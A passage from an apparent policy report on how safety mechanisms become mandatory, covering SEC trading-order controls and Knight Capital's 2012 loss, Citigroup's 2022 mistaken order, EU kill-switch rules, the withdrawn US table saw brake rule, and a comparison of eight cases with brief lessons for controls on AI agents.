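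The broker must have "direct and exclusive control" of the financial limits, so a customer cannot raise its own limits. Under the SEC's *Responses to Frequently Asked Questions Concerning Risk Management Controls* (2014), the broker may raise a limit after an order has hit it, but must record why. The broker may use software from an exchange or another supplier if the supplier is independent of the customer. Every year the broker's chief executive must certify that the controls comply with the rule and that the broker has reviewed them.

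The rule contains no dollar figures, so each broker sets its own limits, which it must be able to justify. In an example with invented limits, a fund has $5 million of credit and has already entered orders worth $4.2 million. Its program tries to buy 10,000 shares at $50.10 each, or $501,000 in total, while the market price is $50.

| Check | Broker's limit | This order | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
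| Permission | Approved accounts, unrestricted shares | Meets both conditions | Pass |
| Price | Within 5 per cent of the market price | 0.2 per cent above it | Pass |
| Size | $1 million per order | $501,000 | Pass |
| Duplicates | Two identical orders per second | The first | Pass |
| Credit | $5 million in total | Brings the total to $4,701,000 | Pass |

The broker sends the order to the exchange. If the program then malfunctions and repeats the order, the duplicate check will let the second copy through, but the credit check will reject it because the total would reach $5,202,000. The broker has to count orders toward the credit limit when it sends them, before it knows whether the exchange will execute them. The faulty program in the SEC's $720 million example would use up an untouched $5 million limit after 833 orders, in less than a second.

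Brokers must run these checks before an order reaches the exchange. SEC staff rejected a method called "chase and cancel", in which the broker lets a bad order through and immediately tries to withdraw it. Their reason was that the exchange might execute the order first.

### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Knight Capital handled about a tenth of all trading in American listed shares. It had been subject to the rule for a year when one of its programs went out of control on 1 August 2012. The details come from the SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), a settlement in which Knight neither admitted nor denied the findings.

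The program, called SMARS, took in customers' "parent" orders and split them into smaller "child" orders, which it sent to the markets. Its servers still held an old function, Power Peg, that Knight had stopped using in 2003. Power Peg used a counter to stop once it had bought or sold enough shares. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the program and did not retest Power Peg. After that change, Power Peg would keep sending child orders without stopping if it ran.

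In July 2012 Knight prepared to join a New York Stock Exchange programme for small investors' orders. Its new code was meant to replace Power Peg and reused the setting that had once switched Power Peg on. A technician missed one of the eight servers when copying the code. Knight did not require a second technician to check the work, and nobody noticed the omission.

From about 8:01 a.m. on 1 August, Knight's systems sent staff 97 emails containing the error "Power Peg disabled". The market opened at 9:30, so staff had time to find the fault. But Knight had not designed these emails as alerts, and staff generally did not read them.

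When trading began, seven servers worked correctly and the eighth started Power Peg. SMARS generated millions of child orders from 212 customer orders, leading to 4 million trades in 154 stocks over about 45 minutes. Technicians looked for the fault while SMARS was still connected to the market. They removed the new code from the seven working servers, which started Power Peg on those as well.

By the time Knight stopped the orders, it had bought about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares in 80 companies and sold about $3.15 billion of shares it did not own in 74 others. It lost more than $460 million on these positions, or about $10 million for each minute of trading. Its parent company merged with GETCO the following July.

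### Why the legal duty did not secure the missing check

Knight checked orders before they reached SMARS, and the 212 parent orders passed because they were genuine. It had no adequate check on child orders as they left for the market, and nothing compared the number of orders leaving SMARS with the number entering it. The rule already required brokers to block duplicate orders and orders that would exceed the firm's own capital limit. Either check, placed after SMARS, could have stopped the trading early.

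Knight had a $2 million limit on the account where the unwanted shares collected, but the limit could not block orders. The final positions came to $6.65 billion, more than 3,000 times the limit. If they had built up at a steady pace, they would have passed $2 million in the first second. Senior staff saw the positions growing on a monitoring screen, but the screen did not show the limits or send alerts, and its figures fell behind when trading was heavy.

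The rule requires controls that are "reasonably designed", and Knight was the first to judge whether its own controls were. Before the rule took effect, its compliance staff listed the existing controls, confirmed that they worked as intended and concluded that the firm complied. They did not consider what would happen if SMARS malfunctioned. In October 2011, a trading desk mistakenly used test data to generate real price quotes and lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight fixed that problem without asking whether its other systems could also send erroneous orders.

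The chief executive's certificate, signed in March 2012, did not help either. It stated only that Knight had "processes" to comply with the rule, when it should have stated that the controls complied. The SEC accepted that this was a drafting mistake and that the chief executive believed Knight was compliant. The certificate added little independent scrutiny because it rested on statements from eight senior employees who believed the same thing.

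Nobody outside Knight had to approve its controls before it could trade. In October 2013 Knight paid a $12 million penalty, less than 3 per cent of its trading loss, in what the SEC (2013) called its first enforcement action under the rule. The risk of such a loss already gave Knight a far stronger financial reason to prevent the accident, so the threat of a larger fine might not have made much difference. The firm needed someone to test what would happen if the router failed, much as launch ranges test a rocket's termination rules against simulated flights.

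### Kill switches in Europe

Knight also had no procedure telling staff when to disconnect a faulty system. In the EU, the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017) requires a firm that uses trading programs to be able to cancel any or all of its unexecuted orders immediately, on every exchange. According to Better Regulation's *Article 12 Kill functionality*, the requirement has applied since 3 January 2018.

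*Kill functionality* (2017), by the EU's securities regulator ESMA, explains that a firm can combine several switches and procedures instead of using one physical button, provided that a single decision withdraws all orders or any chosen group of them. The firm must therefore know which program, trader or client is responsible for each order.

Cancelling orders cannot reverse trades that have already gone through, and a faulty program may simply send new orders. The regulation therefore adds other controls, several of which match gaps at Knight:

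- After a set number of repeated executions, the trading system must switch itself off until a designated member of staff turns it back on.
- A designated person must review any material change to the live trading systems before the firm makes it.
- Monitoring systems must produce alerts within five seconds.
- Firms must test each year that their systems and controls can handle twice the highest message volume of the previous six months.

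A firm must also be able to shut a program down without disrupting the market, and must plan how to manage the program's remaining orders and positions.

Exchanges need a kill switch too. The EU rule reproduced in the FCA Handbook's *Article 18 Prevention of disorderly trading conditions* requires an exchange to be able to cancel a member's unexecuted orders when the member asks and its own systems cannot do so, when orders have been duplicated by mistake, or after the exchange suspends the member. This switch runs on the exchange's computers, so it should still work if a fault has disabled the member's own switch.

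### Citigroup and the 711 warnings

Britain kept similar rules after leaving the EU, and a mistake at Citigroup's London office in 2022 tested them. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) and the Prudential Regulation Authority, part of the Bank of England, both investigated the mistake.

On the morning of 2 May, according to the FCA's *Final Notice* (2024), a trader meant to sell $58 million of shares but typed the amount into the field for the number of units. The software created an order to sell $444 billion of shares in 349 companies. It then displayed 711 warnings in a single pop-up, but the trader could see only the first 18 lines without scrolling down. The Prudential Regulation Authority's *Final Notice* (2024) explains that 65 of the warnings were hard blocks, which a trader cannot override. The other 646 were soft blocks, and the trader dismissed them all without realising the mistake.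 The Therac-25's operators had similarly got used to continuing past error messages.

The hard blocks stopped $248 billion of the order, and further automatic checks stopped about $7 billion more. The remaining $189 billion went to a program that split it into small orders to sell over the rest of the day. Other controls suspended orders worth $163 billion while the program was running. The trader then spotted the mistake and cancelled what was left, 14 minutes after placing the order.

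By then Citigroup had sold $1.4 billion of shares, about 24 times what the trader intended. An index of European shares fell just over 4 per cent at around the same time. Citigroup lost $48 million, and would have lost much more without the automatic controls. The program's slow pace also limited the loss, because the trader had time to cancel when less than 1 per cent of the $189 billion had been sold.

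The people assigned to monitor orders did much worse. The team that normally monitored such orders was on leave, and its replacements did not act on 284 alerts. A second team's software filtered out 226 of 234 alerts about suspended orders, and that team sent an email about the problem 20 minutes after the trader had cancelled the order.

Citigroup's London desk had no hard block on the total value of a basket of shares, which would have stopped the whole order. The equivalent New York desk had used one since May 2013. London did have a hard block for each stock, but it allowed up to $2 billion, and Citigroup later cut that limit to $250 million. The Prudential Regulation Authority had repeatedly told the firm since 2018 that its trading controls were poor.

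In May 2024 the two regulators fined Citigroup a total of £61.6 million, more than it had lost on the trades. According to 11KBW (2024), the chambers of a barrister who advised the Prudential Regulation Authority, this was the authority's first enforcement action under its algorithmic trading rules. As with Knight, the penalty came only after an accident, even though here the regulator already knew the controls were weak.

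### How far the comparison with AI agents goes

Like trading programs, AI agents can repeat a mistake many times before a person notices, and they often depend on an intermediary, such as a payment network or a cloud provider. A broker can limit a customer's trading without understanding the customer's program, because it checks only the orders. A payment network could cap an agent's spending in the same way. But naked access suggests that intermediaries may drop their checks to win business unless their competitors have to apply them too.

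Share orders are unusually easy to check because each one names a security, a quantity and usually a price, so a computer can work out in advance how much money is at stake. An AI agent's actions have no common format or unit of harm. A command that deletes a temporary file may look almost the same as one that deletes a company's only copy of its accounts. Limits on spending or actions per minute would therefore be easier to copy from trading than a general limit on harm.

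A firm can also cancel an order that is still waiting on an exchange, while an agent cannot reliably recall an email it has sent. Orders for shares reach an exchange only through one of its members, but an agent with several accounts may have other routes if one provider blocks it.

Knight's mistake about where to put its checks could easily recur with agents. An agent may turn one user request into hundreds of actions, or pass parts of the work to other agents. A control that checks only the original request would miss a fault in the later steps, just as Knight's checks approved 212 parent orders and missed the millions of child orders that followed.

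## Table saws: a proven mechanism that was not made compulsory

In October 2011, the US Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) began work on a safety rule for table saws. A table saw has a circular blade that sticks up through a flat table, and the user pushes wood into it by hand. The rule would have required the saw to react fast enough that a finger touching the blade suffered only a shallow cut. The American company SawStop had sold saws that could do this since 2004. The commission proposed the rule in 2017 and again in 2023, but withdrew it in 2025.

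### How the brake works

SawStop's saws put a small electrical signal on the blade. The human body conducts electricity, so the signal changes when skin touches the metal. CPSC's *Safety Standard Addressing Blade-Contact Injuries on Table Saws* (2017), the first proposed rule, describes what happens next:

1. A circuit that constantly monitors the signal detects a change beyond a set limit.
2. The circuit releases a spring, which forces an aluminium block into the spinning blade.
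3. The blade stops, typically less than 5 milliseconds after the circuit detects contact, and its momentum carries it below the table.
4. The motor shuts off. Before using the saw again, the user must fit a new brake cartridge and often a new blade.

A finger moving at 1 metre per second travels a millimetre every millisecond, so a small delay makes the cut much deeper. The commission's engineers pushed an artificial finger into a SawStop blade at that speed 11 times. The cuts were between 1.5 and 2.8 mm deep, within the proposed limit of 3.5 mm. Deeper cuts are more likely to damage nerves and arteries.

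The system cannot distinguish a hand from other things that conduct electricity, such as aluminium or very wet wood. Users can switch it off to cut these, and it switches back on after the saw stops. It also protects less well if a hand hits the blade unusually fast. SawStop itself reported more than 7,000 activations without a severe injury, and the commission's tests support that figure.

### The inventor and the manufacturers

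Steve Gass, a patent attorney with a doctorate in physics, invented the brake in 1999 and tested it on hot dogs, then on his own finger. He tried for several years to license it to saw manufacturers, without success, according to Adler (2017) in *Statement Of Commissioner Robert S. Adler on the CPSC Proposed Mandatory Standard*. In April 2003 Gass and his partners petitioned the commission to require this kind of protection. They began selling their own saws in November 2004.

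Gass's side alleged that the manufacturers had a shared understanding that if one of them adopted the brake, injured customers could more easily sue the others for leaving it out. Such a fear would be reasonable, since the court in *The T.J. Hooper* relied on the fact that some tugs already had radios. But the manufacturers also had ordinary reasons to refuse. They would have had to redesign their saws and pay royalties, and damp wood could trigger the brake by mistake.

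SawStop sued the manufacturers in 2014, accusing them of boycotting its technology and manipulating the safety standard. In *SD3, LLC v. Black & Decker* (2015, on Justia), an appeals court found no plausible case that the manufacturers had manipulated the standard. It let the boycott claim continue, but SawStop never proved a boycott and lost a later appeal in 2018 (opinion by Judge Agee).

### The commission's figures

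The second proposal, CPSC's *Safety Standard Addressing Blade-Contact Injuries on Table Saws* (2023), estimates that about 49,000 people a year needed medical treatment after touching a table saw blade. About 9 per cent of these injuries, or roughly 12 a day, were amputations. In 2015, table saws caused almost a fifth of the consumer-product amputations in the commission's hospital data.

The commission put the cost of these injuries at $3.97 billion a year, or about $80,650 each. Amputations accounted for more than half of the total. The proposal compared these costs with the cost of the rule for each type of saw:

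| | Bench saw (portable) | Contractor saw | Cabinet saw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest price in 2023 | $139 | $599 | $1,399 |
| Injury costs over the saw's life | $3,503 | $5,750 | $12,865 |
| Cost of the rule per saw | $338 to $1,210 | $531 to $1,376 | $576 to $1,276 |
| Expected fall in sales | 19 to 57 per cent | 12 to 30 per cent | 7 to 16 per cent |

On these figures, injuries from an average bench saw cost 25 times as much as the cheapest model. The commission estimated that the rule's benefits would exceed its costs by $1.28 billion to $2.32 billion a year. For this estimate, it appears to have assumed that the brake would prevent every injury, but elsewhere it assumed that the brake would eliminate only 90 per cent of injury costs. At 90 per cent, the net benefit would be about $1.1 billion to $2.1 billion a year.

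Pain and suffering, which the commission valued using jury awards, made up 69 per cent of the injury costs. Without it, and at the highest estimate of the rule's cost, the rule would save about $470 million a year and cost about $400 million. The savings would still exceed the cost, but by a much smaller margin.

### The standards committee and the cheaper guard

Underwriters Laboratories (UL), a safety testing and standards organisation, issued the consensus standard for table saws. Since 2010 the standard has required a modular guard, which is a removable cover over the blade. It also requires a riving knife, a metal plate that stops the cut wood from pinching the blade and being thrown back at the user.

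UL spent almost five years developing a test for braking systems and held votes in 2015 and 2016 on adding a braking requirement to the standard. The commission's staff supported it, but both votes failed. Adler blamed the industry's representatives, who voted overwhelmingly against it.

These votes also made a federal rule harder to pass. By law, if manufacturers have adopted a voluntary standard, the commission can override it only if the standard is unlikely to reduce the risk enough or too few firms are likely to follow it. The manufacturers could argue that their guards already solved the problem at a much lower price.

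They had some evidence. A commission study of injuries in 2017 found that the risk was about seven times higher on saws without the new guards. But people who bought the newer saws may have been more careful, and the type of guard was unknown in about a fifth of cases.

National injury figures point the other way. The injury rate was 35 per 10,000 saws in 2010 and 36 in 2019, and the commission found no significant trend through 2021. If half of all saws had changed to guards that cut the risk sevenfold, the rate would have fallen by about 43 per cent. One likely reason is that users remove the guards to see the blade or to make cuts that are impossible with a guard in place. The Power Tool Institute, the manufacturers' trade group, reviewed 299 accidents and found that more than half of the users whose saws came with a modular guard had removed it.

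The economic case depends heavily on who is right in this dispute. The commission acknowledged that if the guards worked as well as its 2017 study suggested, the costs of requiring a brake might slightly exceed the benefits.

### A verdict against Ryobi

In April 2005 Carlos Osorio was cutting wood for a flooring contractor in Massachusetts when his hand slipped into the blade. His employer had bought the saw, a Ryobi, for $179. Osorio sued, and Gass testified that he had shown Ryobi the brake in 2000 and that it would add less than $150 to the price of a saw. The jury awarded Osorio $1.5 million. It also found him 35 per cent at fault, but this did not reduce the award because Ryobi had breached its warranty that the saw was fit for use.

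Ryobi appealed, arguing that a brake would make the saw heavier and more expensive, and so a different product. *Carlos Osorio v. One World Technologies, Inc* (Torruella, 2011) upheld the verdict. Under Massachusetts law, the jury had to weigh the danger against the cost and drawbacks of a safer design, much as in Learned Hand's formula. But Osorio did not have to prove that the brake's benefits exceeded its costs, or that other manufacturers used it.

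The verdict did not change the industry. In 2023 the CPSC knew of only three firms that had ever sold saws with such a system in the United States, and one of them had stopped. The court had decided only that the jury was entitled to find against Ryobi, so another jury could decide differently about a similar saw.

Damages may also have been too small to make manufacturers change their saws. The commission estimated that Americans bought roughly 517,000 bench saws a year. At an extra $150 per saw, the change would cost about $78 million a year, as much as 52 verdicts like Osorio's every year. This rough comparison leaves out legal fees and the manufacturers' ability to raise prices, but it suggests that occasional lawsuits were cheaper than changing every saw.

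### No insurer, large buyer or disaster

There is no clear evidence that insurers made the brake a condition of cover, or that schools as a group refused to buy saws without it. Individual schools and workshops could choose SawStop, but that would not require other manufacturers to change their designs.

Insurers had little control over home workshops, because nobody needs a policy to run a saw in a garage. Adler estimated that society bears about $1 billion a year of the cost of table saw injuries, partly through higher insurance premiums. That cost is spread across many insurers and policyholders, so it may not have given any one of them enough reason to act. Employers' insurers had a more direct interest, since they might have to pay for injuries like Osorio's.

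Schools also had a reason to act. Adler describes Josh Ward, a high school student who lost two fingers while helping his woodwork teacher, despite reportedly following his training. His treatment had cost $350,000 by 2017. Some members of the public suggested requiring the brake only in schools and workplaces, but the commission replied that it had no authority over saws in industrial settings. The federal workplace safety agency, which has that authority, required blade guards but not brakes.

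Large shops could have refused to stock saws without a brake. Instead, in RILA's *Comments on Blade-Contact Injuries on Table Saws*, a coalition that included retailers and manufacturers called for a "cooperative relationship" between the commission and industry.

Congress did not step in either. Twelve amputations in one factory on one day would probably have led to an inquiry, but table saw amputations happened separately, in homes and workshops across the country. When members took an interest in 2024, some from both parties opposed the rule, according to Carrier Management (2025).

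### The case against a rule

Price was the most common objection. The CPSC expected the cheapest bench saws to more than double in price, to $400 or more. Some buyers might then keep an old saw or use a more dangerous tool. Seven of the 23 firms selling table saws in the United States were small businesses, and some might leave the market. In *Advocacy Comments on CPSC's Proposed Safety Standard for Table Saws* (2024), the SBA Office of Advocacy, the government office that speaks for small businesses, called the commission's analysis of these effects deficient.

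Opponents also argued that woodworkers should decide for themselves. Only about 66 of the 437 public comments on the 2017 proposal supported regulation. Some opponents owned a SawStop saw but did not want to force others to buy one. Joe Mohorovic, a commissioner who voted against the proposal, thought there was no market failure because anyone who wanted a brake could already buy one.

Adler replied that people know a blade can cut them but don't know how likely an accident is, and that even careful users get tired or distracted. The argument for choice is strongest for hobbyists, who mostly risk their own fingers, and weaker for people like Osorio and Ward, who used a saw that an employer or a school had chosen.

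### SawStop's patents

The proposed rule limited the depth of cut and left the method to manufacturers, but SawStop's patents made it hard to use another method. In 2016, Bosch began selling a saw that fired a small gas cartridge to push the blade below the table without damaging the blade. It performed about as well as SawStop's in the commission's tests. But SawStop had already filed a patent complaint, and in January 2017 the US International Trade Commission barred Bosch from importing its saw.

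Gass had once tried to sell licences to the manufacturers, but *Companies Allege SawStop Refused to License Safety Tech* (Stuart, 2024) reports that by 2024 several of them were accusing SawStop of refusing to grant any. The commission could not estimate what royalties SawStop might charge, and it left them out of its costs because they transfer money between parties without using up resources. Economists commonly treat payments this way, but buyers would still have faced higher prices.

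In February 2024 SawStop offered to give up US Patent 9,724,840 once a rule took effect. It said opponents had named this patent as their main obstacle (SawStop, 2024). Commissioners Feldman and Dziak (2024) were not persuaded, pointing out in their statement that SawStop owned more than 100 patents and would not commit to licensing the others.

Less than three months after making the offer, SawStop sued the manufacturer Felder over three other patents. Felder's system, which pulls the blade down before a hand reaches it, was the main rival technology that the commission had cited as evidence of competition, so the lawsuit made the offer look much less valuable. The rule never took effect, so SawStop never had to give up the patent.

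### Withdrawal in 2025

The commission had voted 3–2 for the first proposal and 3–1 for the second, so the rule was vulnerable to a change of members. On 20 August 2025 Feldman, by then acting chairman, announced that the commission would withdraw the rule. In the CPSC announcement, he objected to rules that reduce consumer choice or "hand unfair market advantages to foreign competitors" (SawStop's owner is German).

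In September the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces competition law, also recommended dropping the rule. Woodworking Network's *Consumer group blasts FTC for ‘undermining table saw safety standards’* reports that the National Consumers League, an advocacy group, strongly opposed the recommendation and cited 4,000 amputations a year.

The withdrawal became official on 29 September 2025, more than 22 years after Gass's petition. According to the Federal Register notice (2025), the commission would have to publish a new proposal before it could regulate table saw injuries in future. The notice was still in place in August 2026.

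## What the cases share and where they differ

Whether a safety mechanism becomes mandatory depends on more than whether it works. The table saw brake worked well in the government's tests but remained optional, while the pulse oximeter became compulsory before any randomised trial had shown that it saved lives.

The table below compares the eight cases. The numbers in brackets are the years between the date the mechanism was available and the date of the law. "By" marks a latest possible date, so the mechanism may be older and the delay longer.

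| Mechanism | Available | First demanded by | Their power | Law (years of delay) | Measured effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factory boiler inspection | 1866 in the US | The Hartford insurer | Refuse cover | Massachusetts's detailed rules, 1908 (42); South Carolina, 2005 (139) | None for factories; steamboat explosions fell about 65 per cent after the 1852 Act |
| Rocket flight termination | 1947 | US Army range commanders | Refuse a launch | 2006 (59) | No serious public injury by 2019, but nothing to compare this with |
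| Automatic emergency braking | By 2013 | IIHS, which insurers fund | Publish ratings | 2029 (16), or 2031 (18) if NHTSA delays it | 49 per cent fewer rear-end crashes |
| Safety mechanisms in car electronics | By 1994 | Carmakers, from their suppliers | Withhold orders | No general law; UN audits from 2021 (27) | None |
| Protection against medical software faults | By 1985 | Canadian and US regulators | Declare a machine defective | FDA design controls, 1997 (12) | None; one bug killed patients only where interlocks were missing |
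| Anaesthesia monitoring | Basic methods by 1975, oximeters by 1985 | The Doctors' Company, an insurer | Refuse malpractice cover | New Jersey, 1989 (14 and 4) | No fewer complications in a trial too small to detect rare disasters |
| Checks on trading orders | By 2002 | Market regulators | Discipline exchange members | 2011 (9) | None; blocks stopped over half of Citigroup's mistaken order |
| Table saw brake | 2004 | Its inventor | None | Never (22 so far) | Shallow cuts in tests; no national injury data |

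### What the delays mean

Apart from South Carolina's boiler law, the delays range from 4 years for oximeters in New Jersey to 59 for rockets. A long delay did not always leave people unprotected. Rocket companies needed a destruct system to use a military range, so the 59-year delay probably made little difference to safety. Factory owners could run a boiler without insurance, and many did, so the 42 years before Massachusetts issued its rules mattered much more.

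Automatic braking falls between the two. IIHS (2013) launched its first ratings to help buyers choose and to encourage carmakers to adopt the technology faster. Ten years later, and six years before the federal deadline, nearly all new lighter vehicles had automatic braking.

The delays also depend on what counts as a law. Congress regulated steamboat boilers 70 years before Massachusetts issued its rules for boilers on land. The FDA's design controls govern how a company develops a device but don't require any particular interlock.

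### Testing five generalisations

Five patterns seem to run through these histories. In the next table, "fits" means that a case went the way the pattern predicts.

| Case | Accidents set the timing of a rule, not its content | Law follows existing practice | A gatekeeper matters more than the number of injuries | A mandate needs a specification an inspector can check | Mandates come sooner if the mechanism saves money or opens a market |
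|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boilers | Fits | Partly | No | Fits | Partly |
| Rockets | Partly | Fits | Fits | Partly | No |
| Automatic braking | No | Partly | No | Fits | Partly |
| Car electronics | No | Fits | Fits | Partly | Partly |
| Medical software | Fits | Fits | Partly | Partly | Partly |
| Anaesthesia | Partly | Fits | Fits | Fits | Fits |
| Trading | No | Fits | Partly | No | No |
| Table saws | No rule to test | Fits | Fits | No | Fits |

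These verdicts are rough judgements, and eight chosen cases cannot prove a general rule. Most of the evidence is American. Only one case is a clear failure, so the set is little help in estimating how often working mechanisms stay optional. The patterns come from the same cases used to test them, so a good fit is weak evidence and the exceptions are more informative.

No one can measure how much each route contributed, because several usually acted at once. Carmakers, for example, fitted automatic braking while facing ratings, a public pledge, competition and the prospect of a federal rule.

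### Accidents can shape a rule as well as hasten it

*Policy Tragedy and the Emergence of Regulation* (Carpenter and Sin, 2007) describes a common account of where regulation comes from, in which a dramatic event shows the dangers of an unregulated market, the public protests, and politicians respond. According to the main rival account, capture theory, the regulated firms obtain rules that suit them.

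A deadly accident is not enough by itself to make safety rules mandatory. In February 1850, a boiler explosion on Hague Street in Manhattan killed more than 60 people, slightly more than the 58 who died at Brockton in 1905. According to ASME's *George Herman Babcock*, regulators adopted rules based on the ASME code only after another 65 years and thousands more explosions. Massachusetts issued its rules three years after Brockton. One likely reason is that insurers and boiler makers had developed design standards by then, though politicians may also have become more willing to regulate industry.

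*Trajectories of Crisis-Driven Regulatory Change* (Balleisen, 2014) offers a similar explanation. A crisis is more likely to produce significant change if the government has already invested in reforms that stalled. Severe harm, clear villains and victims, repeated crises, and people's sense that the same thing could happen to them also make change more likely. The Senate had passed a steamboat bill before the Moselle exploded, and a federal committee had proposed the FDA's device classes almost six years before the 1976 law. Table saws injured far more people, but one at a time, and there was never a crisis.

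Balleisen adds that even after a crisis, change often takes a decade or more, because both the causes and the remedy are hard to work out. The first edition of ASME's boiler code dates from 1914, nine years after the Brockton explosion. The FDA's design controls took effect ten years after the last Therac-25 overdose.

Three cases do not fit the pattern. No single accident prompted the braking rule, the SEC proposed its trading rule before the flash crash, and Toyota's fatal crashes did not lead to a federal standard for car software.

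In other cases an accident did influence the content of the requirements. The rocket that crashed outside Juárez led the Army to develop a way of stopping stray rockets. The American drug law of 1938 is another example. Senator Royal Copeland introduced the original bill in 1933, and the final legislative step came five years and one day later, according to Cavers's *The Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of 1938*. In 1937 an untested medicine made with a poisonous solvent killed more than 100 people, many of them children. The outcry led Congress to pass the bill and also to rewrite its drug provisions to prevent a repeat.

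A more recent case comes from aviation. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes independent audits of leading AI companies and surveys six other fields for lessons. It describes how two Boeing 737 MAX crashes in 2018 and 2019 killed 346 people and exposed how far the FAA relied on Boeing to certify its own aircraft. A 2020 law then limited manufacturers' self-certification of safety-critical systems.

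Accidents seem most likely to shape a rule when investigators can point to a specific missing safeguard. That supports a suggestion in *Policy Shock* (Balleisen, Bennear and colleagues, 2017) to create permanent expert agencies that investigate causes and recommend reforms, so that governments do not have to start from nothing after each disaster. Across ten cases from offshore oil, nuclear power and finance, the book found that governments' responses to crises ranged from cosmetic changes that hid inaction to tighter standards.

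### Law usually copies what some firms already do

None of the eight cases contradicts this pattern. The FAA copied the launch ranges' requirements, several states adopted the engineers' boiler code, and New Jersey required monitors that some anaesthetists were already using. A regulator that copies existing practice knows that firms can comply and has a text to start from.

The two partial exceptions show what can happen when a government acts before the technology is ready. The Treasury installed the Evans safety guard on steamboats before it was reliable, and engineers eventually forced it out of use. The federal braking standard demands much more than the 2016 pledge, and NHTSA now proposes to delay it. In the agency's announcement, administrator Jonathan Morrison said the technology "has not progressed as much as expected".

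The braking standard may still succeed. A rule that only requires what existing systems already do gives carmakers no reason to improve them, and the deadline could make them solve braking for pedestrians in the dark. But a regulator that asks for more than firms can yet do may have to delay the rule or back down.

It also matters who already uses the practice. SawStop had sold saws with a brake for almost 13 years when the CPSC first proposed its rule. But SawStop was a single outsider with patents, and the established manufacturers voted against adding its kind of protection to their standard.

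A law may still be needed even when good practice can spread without one. In their survey of product testing, Brundage and colleagues found that retailers, insurers and the marketing value of a safety mark persuaded many manufacturers to have their products tested, but the rest often did so only when the law required it. The same was true of boilers, because the owners who most needed inspection were the most opposed to it.

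### Gatekeepers need a reason to refuse

Rockets and table saws are the strongest evidence that the power to require a safety mechanism matters more than the number of injuries. The Juárez crash hurt nobody, but the Army acted because it controlled the range and had to answer for the damage. Table saws injure tens of thousands of Americans a year, but nobody who could block the sale of saws without a brake chose to do so.

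Steamboats and automatic braking show that a gatekeeper is not essential. Congress passed the 1852 Act after explosions had killed hundreds of people on the western rivers. Until then, no insurer or port had forced owners to test their boilers. Carmakers fitted automatic braking even though IIHS could only publish ratings, not stop sales.

A gatekeeper can also fail to use its power. The FDA allowed the sale of the Therac-25, and some brokers let customers skip checks because the customers wanted speed. The FAA had to approve the 737 MAX, but Brundage and colleagues report that Boeing itself certified 96 per cent of the parts. In internal surveys, 39 per cent of the Boeing employees who were supposed to represent the FAA's interests reported "undue pressure" from management, and 29 per cent feared consequences if they raised safety concerns.

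The launch ranges did better partly because they would share the blame for a disaster and had staff who could judge a destruct system for themselves. Strict brokers risked losing customers, at least until the SEC required every broker to run the same checks.

### A specification can be too easy to check

The 1838 Steamboat Act's phrase "sound and fit for use" was too vague to help inspectors much. The 1852 Act required a pressure test with a numerical standard, and explosions fell. Massachusetts's rules were similarly specific, limiting cast-iron boilers to 25 pounds per square inch, for example, according to ASME.

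A clear specification does not guarantee a mandate. The CPSC proposed a maximum depth of cut for table saws, which any laboratory could measure, and then withdrew the rule. Regulators can also mandate a control without specifying it precisely. The SEC requires brokers to set trading limits but lets them choose the values, so one rule can cover very different firms. That flexibility also let Knight Capital conclude that it complied when it did not.

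A firm can also pass an easy test and still offer poor protection. Carmakers have now met the last part of their braking pledge, which covered heavier vehicles. But IIHS (2026) used much harder tests than the pledge's for its first crash avoidance ratings of cargo vans and heavy-duty pickups. Many of these vehicles were rated marginal or poor. At least one vehicle did well in each test, so better systems were possible.

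Financial auditing has a related problem. Brundage and colleagues note that the body that inspects American auditors has repeatedly criticised them for ticking boxes in ways that could miss wider failures. One remedy, from computer security, is penetration testing. A company hires experts to attack its systems as an intruder would and look for weaknesses that are not on any checklist. Such a test would not replace a clear minimum requirement, but it might have shown Knight what its order router could do if it malfunctioned.

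### The savings have to reach the right people

Insurers had evidence early on that automatic braking would save them money. The Volvo XC60 came with low-speed automatic braking as standard, and the Highway Loss Data Institute, an insurance research group linked to IIHS, found that the car had 27 per cent fewer claims for damage to other people's vehicles than comparable SUVs. IIHS based its first ratings partly on this kind of research.

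A later study by the institute helped to show how much automatic braking adds to a warning. IIHS's *Front crash prevention slashes police-reported rear-end crashes* reports that forward collision warning alone cut rear-end crashes by 23 per cent, while warning and automatic braking together cut them by 39 per cent. The results gave insurers a reason to promote the technology, but they did not quickly lead to a law, and NHTSA then cited the carmakers' pledge as a reason not to regulate.

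The CPSC estimated that a brake on table saws would save society more than it cost, but manufacturers would have paid for the redesign while users, employers and insurers would have benefited. New Jersey had a milder version of this problem, because hospitals bought the monitors and anaesthetists received the insurance discount. The state dealt with it by making the monitors compulsory.

Access to a market can be a stronger motive than savings. Aircraft makers and airlines have long needed a good safety record because few people would fly without one. In the European Union, many products cannot go on sale unless the manufacturer declares that they meet safety rules, and riskier products also need an independent assessment.

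Firms may even ask for regulation when they need to win back customers. After Upton Sinclair's 1906 novel *The Jungle* described filthy meatpacking plants, the largest American packers came to support federal inspection, as long as taxpayers paid for it. As *Boiler Wrecks, Tainted Meat, and Other Red Flags* points out, the law also put a heavier burden on their smaller competitors. The tragedy and capture accounts each explain part of that law.

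Rockets and trading do not fit this pattern. Destruct systems made rockets heavier and more expensive, and order checks slowed trades. Launch ranges and the SEC required them anyway, to prevent harm that rocket companies and brokers had too little reason to prevent themselves.

### The Red Flag Acts

A rule can have several of these advantages and still be bad. Britain's Locomotive Act of 1865, the best known of the Red Flag Acts, required at least three people to work any self-propelled road vehicle, with one of them walking at least 60 yards ahead carrying a red flag. The speed limit was 4 mph on open roads and 2 mph in towns, and offenders could be fined up to £10.

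Lindsey's *Boiler Wrecks* shows that Parliament had real dangers in mind. Steam traction engines weighed 12 to 14 tons, frightened horses, blocked narrow lanes and had already caused fatal accidents. The rules were also easy to check, since anyone could see whether someone was carrying a flag. They also suited the railways and horse-drawn carriage operators, which had lobbied for strict limits on a competitor.

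But the numbers had little technical basis. Members of Parliament variously proposed that the flag carrier walk directly in front of the engine, at most 60 yards ahead, or at least 100 yards ahead. One member argued that a 2 mph limit would make engines a greater obstruction than a 10 mph limit would.

The Act's more lasting mistake was to define a locomotive as any road vehicle powered by anything other than animals. When inventors built much lighter motor cars in the 1880s and 1890s, a one-ton car was subject to the same speed limits as a 14-ton engine. Parliament lifted these restrictions only in 1896, when it raised the speed limit to 14 mph.

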